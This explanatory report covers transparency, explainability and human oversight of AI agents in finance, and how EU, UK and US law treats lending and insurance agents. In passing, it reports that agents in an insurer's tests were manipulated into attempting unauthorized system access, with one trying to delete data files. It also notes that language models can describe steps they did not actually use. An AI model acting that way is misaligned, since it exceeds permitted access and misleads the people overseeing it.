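# Transparency, explainability and continuous human oversight requirements for high-risk AI agents in finance

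## AI agents in finance and the terms used to regulate them

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that pursues a goal over several steps, using tools and data, with limited human direction. Banks, insurers and trading firms have begun to use agents to gather documents, call other models and draft or make decisions. Lawmakers and financial supervisors, chiefly in the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States, expect firms to disclose information about these systems, explain their outputs and keep people in control of them. Some of these expectations are binding law, while others are supervisory guidance. Much of the literature consists of researchers' proposals that no authority has adopted.

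All of these texts use the same small set of terms, though not always in the same sense. The definitions below come from the June 2026 consultation text of *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a set of voluntary practices from the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates the work of national financial authorities. In the EU's AI Act, "high-risk" is a legal category for listed uses that carry the strictest duties, whereas the Financial Stability Board uses the term for a judgement that each firm makes about its own systems.

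### Scoring models, chatbots and agents

A credit scoring model takes a fixed list of facts about an applicant, such as income, existing debts and the age of the oldest account, and returns a number that ranks the applicant by likelihood of repayment. A person or another program has to supply the facts and act on the number. A chatbot built on a large language model (a model trained on huge quantities of text to generate more of it) accepts a much wider range of input, but in its basic form it only replies to what a user types and then does nothing until the user types again.

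An agent runs in a loop. Software gives a language model a goal and a list of tools. The model generates a next step, such as a request to open a file. The software carries out that step and returns the result, which the model uses to generate another step. The loop continues until the task is finished or the agent reaches a limit. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Finance*, a research survey by Aldridge, An and colleagues (2026), describes a common design called ReAct, which alternates reasoning with tool calls in this way, and a variant that adds a stage in which the agent reviews its earlier output.

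A classical trading algorithm executes a fixed strategy, and a generative model writes an investment report when someone asks for one. An agentic trading system would pursue portfolio objectives that human managers had set. It would watch the market continuously, change its strategy as conditions changed, coordinate with other agents and maintain its own risk controls.

Aldridge and colleagues reserve the word "agentic" for systems that formulate goals and learn as they go, and few of the systems that financial firms have publicly described do both. The Financial Stability Board's definition is broader and covers systems designed to carry out complex, extended tasks on their own, often with limited human oversight. The broader definition is more useful for regulation, because even a simple agent changes what has to be explained. Explaining a scoring model means showing how it weighed the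 inputs it was given. An agent selects many of its inputs itself and creates some of them by reading documents, so those steps need explaining too.

It is also less repeatable. In one of the board's examples, an agent has a short, simple list of operational tasks and gets its instructions on what to do next from a language model. Because the model's output is probabilistic, the agent might duplicate a task, perform tasks in the wrong order or attempt something outside its remit.

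### A loan refused in error

In a fictional case, a bank uses a lending agent to handle loan applications. The agent reads an applicant's bank statements and records three adverse facts: a high debt ratio, a short account history and a missed payment. It then calls a scoring model, which returns a score of 560, below the pass mark of 620. The agent refuses the loan and writes to the applicant.

The applicant had not missed a payment. The agent had misread a direct debit that the bank had reversed. The scoring model calculated the score correctly from the facts it received, including the false entry. The applicant fell 60 points short, and the score alone does not show how many of those points were due to the false entry.

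### How much autonomy firms now grant

Real lenders already use similar software for both halves of this case. The Financial Stability Board reports that several banks have developed machine-learning models that approve or decline credit applications, particularly for credit cards and car loans. Using software to read the paperwork is newer. A medium-sized regional bank has built an "AI Approver Assistant" for loans to small and medium-sized businesses, in which a generative model extracts figures from financial documents, drafts the credit narrative and helps to detect risks. Preparing a preliminary proposal used to take more than a day and now takes 15 minutes. In the bank's tests, the system matched manual reviewers at spotting inconsistent data and possible signs of fraud, and credit approvers rated more than 70% of its generated content as valuable reference material.

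Its accuracy in extracting financial data was "over 80%". The board does not give the exact figure or define an error, but a rate near the bottom of that range would leave almost one item in five wrong, and one of those items could be a misread direct debit. Human approvers at that bank work from the material, whereas the agent in the fictional case sends the refusal itself.

The board's most detailed account of a working agent is about card fraud. A large international bank already monitored more than 80 million signals a day across card payments, online payments and digital banking. Its engineers took three months to build an agent that looks for new fraud patterns, assesses their severity and drafts detection rules to intercept them. The bank's fraud analysts review and approve every new rule before it goes live. The agent has helped write or revise three-quarters of the card fraud rules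 the bank uses.

The board does not name the bank, but the details match an agent described by the Commonwealth Bank of Australia (CommBank, 2026). The board says the agent helped cut fraud losses by more than a fifth between the first half of the 2025 financial year and the same period a year later. CommBank attributes that fall partly to its fraud detection technology as a whole, so the agent's own share is unknown.

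A large insurer gives its system a similar degree of autonomy. Sales staff email a client's details to the underwriting team, which receives about 4,000 such requests a month. The system analyses each email and drafts a preliminary assessment in about 45 seconds, a task that used to take the team one to three days. Underwriters then review the draft. In lending, fraud and insurance alike, the system prepares a draft quickly and with some autonomy, and an employee reviews it before the firm commits to a decision.

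Trading firms have long used algorithms, but the Financial Stability Board found little evidence of generative AI in fully autonomous trading. Firms are exploring agents that scan the news, generate signals and prepare execution instructions. The time agents may run unattended is also growing. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* reports that JPMorgan's chief analytics officer, Derek Waldron, spoke of plans to deploy agents during 2026 that work on their own for hours. Waldron added that longer-running agents were not yet ready for corporate use because of security concerns.

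Some evidence supports those concerns. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026), a news report on the board's final text, describes how a large life insurer found in testing that people could manipulate AI agents into trying to enter systems without authorization. One agent tried to delete data files.

### Transparency, explainability and interpretability

The Financial Stability Board defines a system as transparent to the extent that suitable information about it reaches the people who need it, including the firm's directors and managers, its customers and the authorities. Explainability is a property of the system itself, the extent to which people can understand how it turns inputs into outputs. This includes the factors or logic behind an output, the relative importance of the inputs, and how the relationships between inputs and outputs change with context.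 The board stresses that explainability is a matter of degree.

A system can easily be explainable or transparent without being both. For example, a lender might score applicants with a short table of points. Any employee could work out by hand why a particular applicant failed, so the system is highly explainable. But if the lender's letter contains only the word "declined", the system is not transparent to the applicant.

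One of the board's examples shows the reverse. An insurer buys a language model to help its claims staff, and the vendor admits that it does not fully understand how the model produces a given output. The insurer trains its staff in the model's limitations and sets clear limits on its use. Everyone who works with the model therefore has honest information about it, even though nobody can explain how it reaches its outputs.

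The same insurer prompts the model to list the steps it took to reach each answer. This resembles explainability but may not provide it, because recent research, which the insurer knows about, has found that a language model may describe one set of steps while using another. An explanation is called faithful if it describes what actually produced the decision, and an unfaithful explanation can read just as well as a faithful one.

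The Financial Stability Board discusses interpretability only in a footnote, which defines it as "the ease or difficulty of predicting" what a system will do and then treats this as equivalent to the degree to which people can understand the cause of a decision. These are arguably two ideas. An analyst who has watched a fraud model for years may predict very well which payments it will flag without knowing how it weighs the evidence. A specialist may also be able to work out afterwards why a model with hundreds of interacting inputs turned down one borrower, even though nobody could have predicted the refusal. Where a legal or supervisory text uses "interpretable", it is worth checking which meaning its drafters intended.

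Explanations also differ in scope. Global explainability covers a system's overall behaviour, such as the main factors that drive a credit model's scores across all borrowers. Local explainability covers a single output, such as one borrower's score. For agents, the Financial Stability Board extends local explainability to the whole reasoning path, meaning the sequence of reasoning steps, tool calls and intermediate decisions that led to the outcome.

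The fictional loan shows why the stretch is necessary. A local explanation of the scoring model alone could correctly list the high debt ratio, short account history and missed payment that the model received, and how much each contributed to the 560. The bank would still have wronged the applicant, because the agent misread the statement one step earlier.

### Human oversight

The Financial Stability Board regards human oversight as meaningful only where people have enough ability, authority and incentive to intervene, and contrasts this with oversight carried out only as a formality. Human oversight is possible even when a system cannot be explained. One insurer that uses a language model it cannot explain requires qualified staff to check the output before anyone uses it, and sends none of it directly to customers. The board lists closer human scrutiny among the controls that can compensate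 when a system is hard to explain. A reviewer who cannot see why a system reached a conclusion has less to review, but a claims adjuster can often still compare the output with the claim file. A system can also be explainable without human oversight, as when a bank automatically applies a printed points table to every applicant.

Almost every text on the subject describes two forms of human oversight. With a human-in-the-loop, a person approves each decision before it takes effect. The board suggests this where accuracy matters more than speed, as in approving a health insurance claim. With a human-on-the-loop, a person watches the system and intervenes only when needed. The board's example is a chatbot that handles routine enquiries and alerts an employee when it detects that a customer is frustrated. For highly autonomous systems, including agents, the board adds a "human-in-command", who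 decides how much autonomy the system gets and sets its boundaries.

These labels describe a single decision better than they describe an agent, which makes many decisions. CommBank describes its fraud agent as human-in-the-loop, which is accurate in the sense that people approve its rules. But the bank processes more than 20 million payments a day on average, too many for analysts to approve each application of a rule. A firm's claim that it keeps a human in the loop therefore means little unless we know which decisions the human approves.

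Either arrangement could miss the error in the loan case. If an employee had to approve each refusal, they would see three ordinary-looking reasons and a score of 560, well under the pass mark of 620. They would find the mistake only by opening the statement and tracing the direct debit to its reversal. If an employee reviewed only borderline scores, they would probably never see this application.

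### Four audiences for an explanation

The Financial Stability Board believes firms should tailor information to the person receiving it, since customers, auditors, risk managers, directors and authorities differ in expertise and in what they have to decide. Four audiences matter most for a decision like the loan refusal.

The customer needs an explanation to understand the decision, correct it if it is wrong and contest it if it is unfair. In the fictional case, the applicant knows that the bank reversed the debit and may well be the person best placed to catch the error, but only if the letter mentions a missed payment, and preferably which one. "Your score was below our minimum" would be true but would give the applicant nothing to dispute. The board does not think firms must tell customers about AI in all circumstances, but it suggests that they may need to disclose when AI might materially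 influence a decision, and what rights the customer has to an explanation or redress.

An employee who reviews the decision has a narrower purpose, to decide whether it should stand. The agent's reasons alone are not much help, because they looked sensible. The employee also needs to see the evidence, which is the line in the statement and what the agent took it to mean.

Validators and auditors look beyond individual cases. A validator is a specialist, independent of the developers, who tests whether a model is sound enough for its intended use. An auditor checks whether the firm's controls work as the firm describes them. If an agent misreads a debit, both want to know how often it mistakes reversals for missed payments, whether the mistakes affect some groups of customers more than others, and whether an update to the underlying language model made the problem worse. To answer these questions,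 they need comparable records of many decisions. According to the Financial Stability Board, validating a system, detecting bias and distinguishing causes from correlations all become harder when the system is difficult to explain.

The supervisor is the public authority that oversees the bank. It needs explanations to judge whether the bank complies with the law and controls its risks, but it depends heavily on what the bank chooses to show it. To reduce that dependence, the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, is running Project Noor with the Hong Kong Monetary Authority, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority and the Saudi Central Bank. They aim to build a prototype that lets supervisors examine a bank's model themselves. It would use techniques that convert the model's logic into plain language and simple visuals and indicate how sensitive a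 decision is to a change in each factor.

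## Which financial agents the law treats as high-risk

A system can be high-risk under the EU's AI Act, and so subject to the Act's strictest duties, for either of two reasons. It may be a safety component of a regulated product such as a medical device, which is rarely relevant in finance, or its purpose may match a use listed in Annex III. That list is exhaustive, and only the European Commission can add to it, through a formal procedure.

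Two entries on the list concern banks and insurers. Point 5(b) covers systems intended to evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons (people, not companies) or establish their credit score, except systems for detecting financial fraud. Point 5(c) covers risk assessment and pricing for natural persons in life and health insurance. Trading algorithms and anti-money-laundering systems are not on the list, though commentators sometimes add them.

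The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, contains the most detailed reading of these entries. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reported that consultation would run until 23 July and that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year. In early December the May draft was still the current text. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but national authorities will probably follow them.

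### Credit scoring and insurance pricing

Whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, as its provider describes it in instructions, sales materials and technical documents. The provider is the firm that develops the system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system under its own authority. A bank that builds a lending agent for its own use is both provider and deployer.

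A high-risk system remains high-risk even if a person reviews its decisions, as when a bank employee approves each refusal. The European Commission reasons that human involvement cannot change what a system is for, and that oversight is one of the duties that follow from high-risk status.

The Commission takes creditworthiness to mean a person's ability and willingness to pay what they owe. A credit score is any representation of that, whether a number, a ranking or a label. A credit agency's scoring system is high-risk even if the agency only supplies scores and lenders make the loan decisions. Point 5(b) does not cover a system that only sets interest rates, even if it uses an existing score, but it covers an agent that assesses the borrower and sets the rate in one process. It also excludes systems that value collateral, monitor existing loans or help applicants fill in the application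 form, and agents that handle complaints about refusals without reassessing the applicant.

The draft also limits point 5(b) to essential credit, which the Commission infers from the Annex III heading above it, on access to essential services. Mortgages, ordinary loans and increases in a card limit count as essential, but premium credit cards, travel loans and margin lending, in which clients borrow against their securities, do not. To avoid the high-risk label, the provider must show that its system is solely for non-essential services, since a system for both kinds is high-risk. Point 5(b) itself does not distinguish between essential and non-essential credit, so a court might reject this reading.

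In insurance, risk assessment means evaluating a person's risk profile to decide whether to offer or withdraw cover, and on what terms. The Commission includes private long-term care insurance, some personal pensions and life policies that pay off a loan if the borrower dies. Car and home insurance are excluded. The large insurer whose system drafts underwriting assessments in 45 seconds would be using a high-risk system in the EU if it sold life cover to individuals, but not if it insured their cars. Claims handling is also excluded, even in health insurance, although a wrongly rejected claim can hurt a customer as much as a refused policy.

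### Fraud and money laundering

The fraud exception in point 5(b) covers tools that look for forged identity papers or altered bank statements. Fraud detection must be the system's main purpose, but the lender may then use the output in its credit assessment. Point 5(c) has no such exception, so a life insurer's underwriting system remains high-risk even if it also looks for fraud. A fraud feature falls outside the high-risk category only if it amounts to a separate system.

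The European Commission says that the fraud exception does not extend to anti-money-laundering systems, but this does not make them high-risk. A system needs an exception only if Annex III would otherwise cover it, and an agent that raises money-laundering alerts does not assess creditworthiness. Annex III also lists certain law enforcement uses, but a firm that screens its own customers to meet its legal obligations, such as the accounting firm in the Commission's example, acts for itself and not for the police.

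An agent that flags money laundering may fall under point 5(b) if its alerts also feed into an applicant's credit score and the provider intends that use.

### The exemption for minor tasks

Article 6(3) exempts a system on the list if it is intended for one of four minor roles:

- performing a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into fixed folders;
- improving the result of work that a person has already completed;
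- detecting patterns in past human decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- preparing for an assessment, for example by finding the relevant rules.

Providers judge for themselves whether they qualify. They must document their assessment and enter the system in an EU database before it goes on the market or into service. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, simplified the database entry but kept both duties. Authorities can ask to see the assessment and can fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules.

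A system that profiles people never qualifies for the exemption. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their economic situation or reliability. The Act takes this definition from the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's data protection law. Scoring someone's likelihood of repayment is plainly profiling, though merely sorting people by age is not necessarily. In consumer lending, the exemption is therefore available only to tools that do not evaluate the applicant at all.

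### The lending agent and the credit memo

The fictional agent that refused a loan because of a misread direct debit would clearly be high-risk, assuming the loan was an ordinary one. The applicant was a natural person, and the agent's purpose was to assess creditworthiness, which it did by profiling the applicant.

Under the European Commission's draft, the high-risk duties would cover the component of the fictional bank's system that misread the bank statement, although its classification is less straightforward. A provider that considered this component alone might exempt it, because the Act's recitals (the explanatory text before its articles) give turning unstructured data into structured data as an example of a narrow procedural task, and extracting payments from a statement looks much like that. But under the draft, a component loses the exemption if it belongs to a larger system whose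 joint output materially influences an individual decision, and the draft specifically mentions agentic systems.

An agent might instead only draft a credit memo, leaving a loan officer to score the applicant and decide. The Commission's draft gives no example of this, but in the close parallel of public benefits, the Commission would exempt a tool that summarises medical reports for a case handler who must check the relevant information before deciding. By analogy, a memo that sets out an applicant's income and debts might also be exempt. A memo that calls the applicant's repayment capacity weak and recommends refusal would not be, because the Commission does not accept "a specific recommendation or evaluation of the case" as preparatory work. Producing such a memo would probably also count as profiling.

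This distinction may be hard to apply in practice. The Commission considers that a tool goes beyond a procedural task when it labels material as useful or less useful to the human assessor. A language model that condenses twelve months of statements into a one-page memo sorts material in a similar way, even if the memo contains no recommendation.

### Loans to small businesses

Point 5(b) does not cover agents that assess only companies. The regional bank's "AI Approver Assistant", which drafts credit narratives for business loans, would therefore not be high-risk in the EU if all the borrowers were incorporated.

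Sole traders are harder to classify. The European Commission counts them as natural persons, even in their business activities. But in one example, it concludes that a system scoring the owner of an unincorporated business does not evaluate a natural person if it uses only business data. Many sole traders use the same account for their household and their business, so an agent that reads their bank statements will process both household and business data.

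The draft's treatment of personal guarantees is also awkward. A system for company loans falls outside the high-risk category only if its provider does not intend it to evaluate the personal finances of natural persons. Yet when an owner personally guarantees a company loan, the Commission also excludes the assessment of that owner, because the company is the main beneficiary of the credit. A bank that uses one agent for every kind of business borrower would be safer treating it as high-risk, since a system intended to assess natural persons is covered even if it also assesses companies.

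### Trading, investment advice and payments

No entry in Annex III covers trading agents. The Commission also says that buying securities and accessing margin trading or complex financial instruments are not essential services. Trading agents must instead comply with the EU's rules on algorithmic trading.

Robo-advice (automated investment advice) is not on the list either. Under the draft, systems that assess whether a product suits a customer fall outside point 5(b), as long as the result is not used in a credit assessment. A robo-adviser that also assessed customers' risk for life insurance would fall under point 5(c).

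An agent that only sends or schedules payments is not high-risk, because it does not assess creditworthiness. But the Commission counts payment services as essential, including a temporary overdraft that allows a transaction to go through. If the agent evaluates whether a customer can be trusted with that overdraft, point 5(b) applies. The law firm William Fry points out that if one function of a system with a broad purpose is a high-risk use, the whole system is high-risk.

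### Where the regulated system begins and ends

The Act's duties apply to an "AI system", and a lending workflow could contain several. The regulated system might be the scoring model alone, the agent that calls it, or the whole process from opening the bank statement to sending the letter. In the fictional case, the scoring model worked correctly, so if it were the only regulated system, the bank could test and document it thoroughly without examining the component that made the mistake.

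The European Commission favours the wider view and treats several AI systems as one when they jointly influence an individual decision, so that providers cannot avoid the rules by splitting a product into harmless-looking parts. A lawyer quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons called this "a particularly helpful signal" given how common agentic systems are becoming. Procedural functions can still be exempt if they are genuinely separable and do not materially influence how anyone examines an individual case.

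Banks' capital models complicate this. Under the internal ratings-based approach, EU banks can use their own estimates of default to calculate how much capital they must hold. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) observes that banks have struggled to apply the AI Act alongside the strict rules that already govern these models. Under the Commission's draft, a system used solely to calculate capital is not high-risk, but one that also scores applicants is. If a bank uses separate systems for the two tasks and the scoring system takes the capital model's output as an input, only the scoring system is high-risk.

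The capital model in that example contributes to decisions about individuals, yet the Commission does not treat the two as one system. This is probably because the capital model has its own purpose, whereas the document reader inside a lending agent exists only to serve the lending decision. But many banks will buy one document reader for lending, complaints and personnel files, and it is unclear whether that reader would count as part of the lending agent or as a separate system. The Commission accepts that the boundary needs case-by-case assessment, which may involve describing the system's components, objectives and connections to other systems.

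Such a description is difficult to write for an agent. A conventional scoring system has the same parts for every applicant, but an agent can choose its tools as it works and may use different ones for different applicants.

### When a bank becomes the provider

Providers have heavier duties than deployers, including preparing the technical documentation and assessing whether the system conforms to the Act. Under Article 25, a bank that buys a high-risk agent becomes its provider if it puts its own name on the agent or substantially modifies it. The bank also becomes the provider if it changes the purpose of an agent that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk.

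If a bank buys a general-purpose office agent and uses it to assess loans, who is responsible depends largely on how the vendor sold it. If the vendor presented the agent as suitable for almost anything and did not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as part of its intended purpose, particularly where they were feasible and foreseeable. The vendor would then already be the provider of a high-risk system, even if its terms of service forbade credit assessment but its sales materials promoted it. If the vendor clearly and consistently excluded such uses, the bank has changed the agent's purpose and becomes the provider.

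The bank may then struggle to get the information it needs. Under the European Union's July amendments, the original provider must normally give the new provider sufficient technical documentation, tell it about known limitations and failure modes, and allow it access for testing. The original provider owes none of this if it clearly specified that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one. So if a vendor properly excludes lending, the bank has a provider's duties but no right to the vendor's documentation under this rule.

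Another part of Article 25 might help the bank. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of the AI systems, models and tools within it to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs in order to comply. This rule exempts some free and open-source components, but it has no exception for vendors that prohibited high-risk uses. It is unclear whether a bank could rely on the rule against such a vendor.

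The legal treatment of smaller adaptations is also uncertain. A bank might buy an agent designed for lending, then rewrite its instructions, connect its own scoring model or replace the underlying language model. The Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not plan for in its original conformity assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. A vendor can therefore give customers more room to adapt an agent by planning for likely changes in that assessment. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from a Brussels think tank, notes that official guidelines on substantial modification and on responsibilities along the supply chain are still in preparation.

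Who provides the system also affects who enforces the Act. National financial supervisors oversee systems that banks provide themselves. If an AI company builds a lending agent on its own general-purpose model and sells it, the July amendments make the EU's AI Office the sole supervisor of that company under the Act. A bank that uses the agent remains under national supervision, so two authorities could investigate the same refused loan.

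### When the duties start

The European Union postponed the start of the high-risk rules for Annex III uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Firms that follow the official standards are presumed to comply with the corresponding requirements. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, shows that only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by then.

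Systems already on the EU market or in service before 2 December 2027 must meet the high-risk duties only if their design changes significantly on or after that date. This grace period depends on when the first unit of a given type and model entered the market. A vendor that lawfully sells a lending agent to one bank in November 2027 can keep selling it to others in 2028 without meeting the new requirements, as long as its design stays the same. The grace period has no fixed end for private firms, but systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The July amendments replaced the August 2026 cut-off that still appears in the Commission's May draft.

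For credit models that banks also use to calculate capital, the Commission points to the definition of a material change in existing banking rules. Agents have no comparable definition. Vendors may replace the language model inside an agent several times a year, and neither the amended Act nor the draft settles whether that is a significant change of design. If it is, few agents will keep their grace period for long, and some banks may be tempted to stay on an older model to avoid losing theirs.

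### Triggers in other laws

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Its strictest category is "high-impact" AI, which includes systems for loan screening. The government said it would not impose fines for at least the first year.

Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, calls a system "high-risk" if it makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a consequential decision about a consumer. These include decisions about lending and any kind of insurance, although banks and insurers under comparable supervision have separate ways to comply. Legislators postponed the law from February to June 2026 and continued to debate replacing it, so lenders need to check which version applies.

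California's privacy agency adopted rules on automated decisions in 2025. They cover technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human judgement in significant decisions, including those on lending. Businesses that already use such technology must comply from 1 January 2027. The final list of significant decisions does not include insurance, and the underlying privacy law exempts much of the customer data that banks hold under federal rules. The rules do not apply if a human reviewer understands the system's output, weighs it against other information and has the authority to change the decision, whereas in the EU such a reviewer would not change the system's high-risk status.

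## The explanation owed to a customer

When an AI agent refuses a loan, several laws can entitle the applicant to an explanation. In the EU, these are the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the national laws that implement the new Consumer Credit Directive, and the AI Act. The UK has its own version of the GDPR, which Parliament amended in 2025, and US lenders must give reasons under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974. These laws differ mainly in whether the customer has to ask, how much detail the lender must give, and whether the duty still applies when an employee takes part in the decision.

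### Decisions taken without a person

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Recital 71 gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A lender may still automate such decisions if this is necessary for a contract with the applicant, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the applicant explicitly consents. A lender that relies on contract or consent must at least let the applicant obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

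Article 15(1)(h) provides the accompanying right to information. Applicants who ask can find out whether the lender takes such decisions and obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the likely consequences for them. The lender normally has a month to reply.

Lawyers disagreed for years about whether the GDPR gives people a right to have an individual decision explained, because the word "explanation" appears only in recital 71, and recitals are not binding. Some courts took the narrow view. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) reports that an appeal court in Amsterdam required a company to disclose only the weights its system gave to each factor across all cases, and that Austria's Federal Administrative Court took a similar position. A loan applicant would learn from such a disclosure that missed payments matter, but not that the lender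 had recorded one against them.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has since settled much of this in two cases about credit scores. In the first, *SCHUFA* (C-634/21, December 2023), a German lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a credit agency, gave her a poor score. She asked the agency what data it held and how it had scored her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions.

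The Court rejected SCHUFA's reading. It interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score, and noted that a loan application with an inadequate score almost always fails. Producing the score is therefore an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The Court was concerned that SCHUFA's reading would leave a gap in protection, because the agency that held the relevant information would not have to give an explanation, and a lender that did have to give one might lack that information.

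### The ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*

*SCHUFA* established who owes the information but left open what it must contain. The CJEU took up that question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her insufficiently creditworthy. The data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the assessment. The company told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting" and sent her a score that suggested very good credit standing, but it did not explain how such a score could lead to a refusal.

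An Austrian court found the information inadequate in 2019, but the city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, concluded that the company had done enough. The customer then challenged the city's decision in another court. That court appointed an expert, who proposed that Dun & Bradstreet disclose the personal data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. To let her check this information, the company would also have to supply a list of scores covering the six months before and after her own.

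The CJEU held that Article 15(1)(h) confers "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated mechanism works and of the result it produced for the customer. Even if the system is complex, the company must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the customer's data, concisely and intelligibly, so that she can understand which of her data the system used.

But the Court did not adopt the expert's list. A company cannot comply merely by handing over a complex formula, such as an algorithm, or by describing every step in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The Court suggested that the Austrian court might accept a counterfactual explanation, which states how far different personal data would have changed the result, but it did not make such an explanation compulsory.

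Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on trade secrecy, and Austrian law generally excluded access where it would compromise a business secret. The Court held that EU law does not allow such a general exclusion. A company that believes the explanation contains trade secrets or other people's data must give the protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the customer may see.

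Under the ruling, a bank that sends an applicant its lending agent's full log, with every tool call and intermediate note, would probably fail the test for the same reason as one that sends a formula. The explanation must also concern what the bank "actually applied", so a fluent account of a refusal is not enough if the refusal came from a different process. The judgment therefore supports a legal requirement of faithfulness, although the Court did not use that word and the case did not involve a language model.

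The Court pointed out that a customer who wants to check the accuracy of the underlying data can rely on the general right of access at the start of Article 15(1). In the fictional case, the applicant could use that right to obtain the entry for the missed payment, then demand its correction under Article 16. For this error, a copy of the data might be more useful than any explanation of the model.

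### When an employee takes part

*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) notes that many scholars doubt the value of the GDPR right because it covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. A bank might hope to avoid Article 22 by asking an employee to confirm each refusal. In guidelines adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018, European data protection authorities regard human involvement as genuine only if the person has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data. The guidelines are not binding, though the CJEU cited them with approval in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* on what an explanation should contain.

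An employee's review probably takes a decision outside Article 22 if the employee opens the bank statements and sometimes overturns the agent's decisions, but probably not if they see only a failing score and some plausible reasons and then click "confirm".

A loan officer who reads the agent's memo carefully and nearly always follows it is harder to classify. Under *SCHUFA*, the memo itself may count as the decision, because the officer draws strongly on it. But that case involved two companies, and the gap that worried the Court is less likely to arise inside a single bank, which holds the information whoever decides. Frequent agreement may also mean only that the agent is accurate, and the Court did not say what percentage of agreement would make the memo the decision. To rely on human involvement, a bank would need to show what its officers examined, what they could change and how often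 they disagreed with the agent.

The European Commission has proposed changes to the GDPR, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that they were still being negotiated after the AI Act amendments became law.

### Consumer credit from November 2026

For ordinary consumer loans, this uncertainty about human involvement now matters much less. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), the new Consumer Credit Directive, gives consumers rights whenever the creditworthiness assessment "involves the use of automated processing of personal data", even if the decision is not based solely on that processing. A lender whose agent only extracts figures from bank statements for a loan officer would seem to be covered.

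Under Article 18(8), the consumer can request human intervention from the lender. The directive defines this as a right to:

- a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effects on the decision;
- express a view;
- a review of both the assessment and the decision.

A lender that let an agent write and send the explanation unsupervised would take a legal risk. The explanation is part of "human intervention", so a customer could reasonably object that no human had intervened.

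The lender does not have to volunteer any of this when it refuses a loan. Article 18(9) requires it to tell the consumer about the refusal without delay and to mention debt advice services where relevant. Where applicable, it must also disclose that it used automated processing and explain how to obtain a human assessment and contest the decision. Because the refusal letter can omit the reasons, an applicant who does not ask for them may never discover the supposed missed payment.

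Article 18(3) may help this applicant more than the right to an explanation. It requires lenders to use "relevant and accurate information", verify it appropriately and keep a record of it. A bank would struggle to show that it had complied if it let an agent treat a reversed direct debit as a missed payment without checking it against the statement.

A directive binds member states, so consumers rely on the national law that implements it for these rights. In Germany, the new rules also cover small loans and "buy now, pay later" products, according to *Neues Kreditrecht ab 20. November 2026*, a guide from the consumer advice body Verbraucherzentrale NRW. The directive does not cover mortgages or business loans, including those to sole traders.

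Górski finds the content of the new right "anything but clear", since "logic" could mean anything from the categories of data used to a set of formulas. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* narrows the possible meanings if courts read "logic" in the directive as they do in the GDPR. Górski would go further and require what he calls "justifiable AI". A bank would then justify a refusal much as a judge justifies a ruling, by setting out the facts, the applicable rules and an argument connecting them, without describing the model's internal calculations.

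Such a letter would be far easier to contest than a list of weights. But Górski deliberately separates how someone reaches a decision from how they justify it afterwards, and the CJEU requires an account of what the company actually applied. A well-argued letter written after the decision, with little connection to the agent's processing, would satisfy his standard better than the Court's.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

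*Article 86* of the AI Act (reproduced on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk) gives people a right to an explanation of decisions that a deployer takes "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system in Annex III. The right therefore applies even when an employee makes the final decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain the system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken". In the fictional case, the bank has this duty even if it bought the agent from a vendor.

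Under Article 86(3), this right applies only "to the extent that" other EU law does not already provide for it. Górski concludes that the Consumer Credit Directive entirely displaces it for credit scoring. Arroyo Amayuelas (2025), in *Automated processing of data in the granting of credits*, instead sees the GDPR and the AI Act as necessary complements to the directive.

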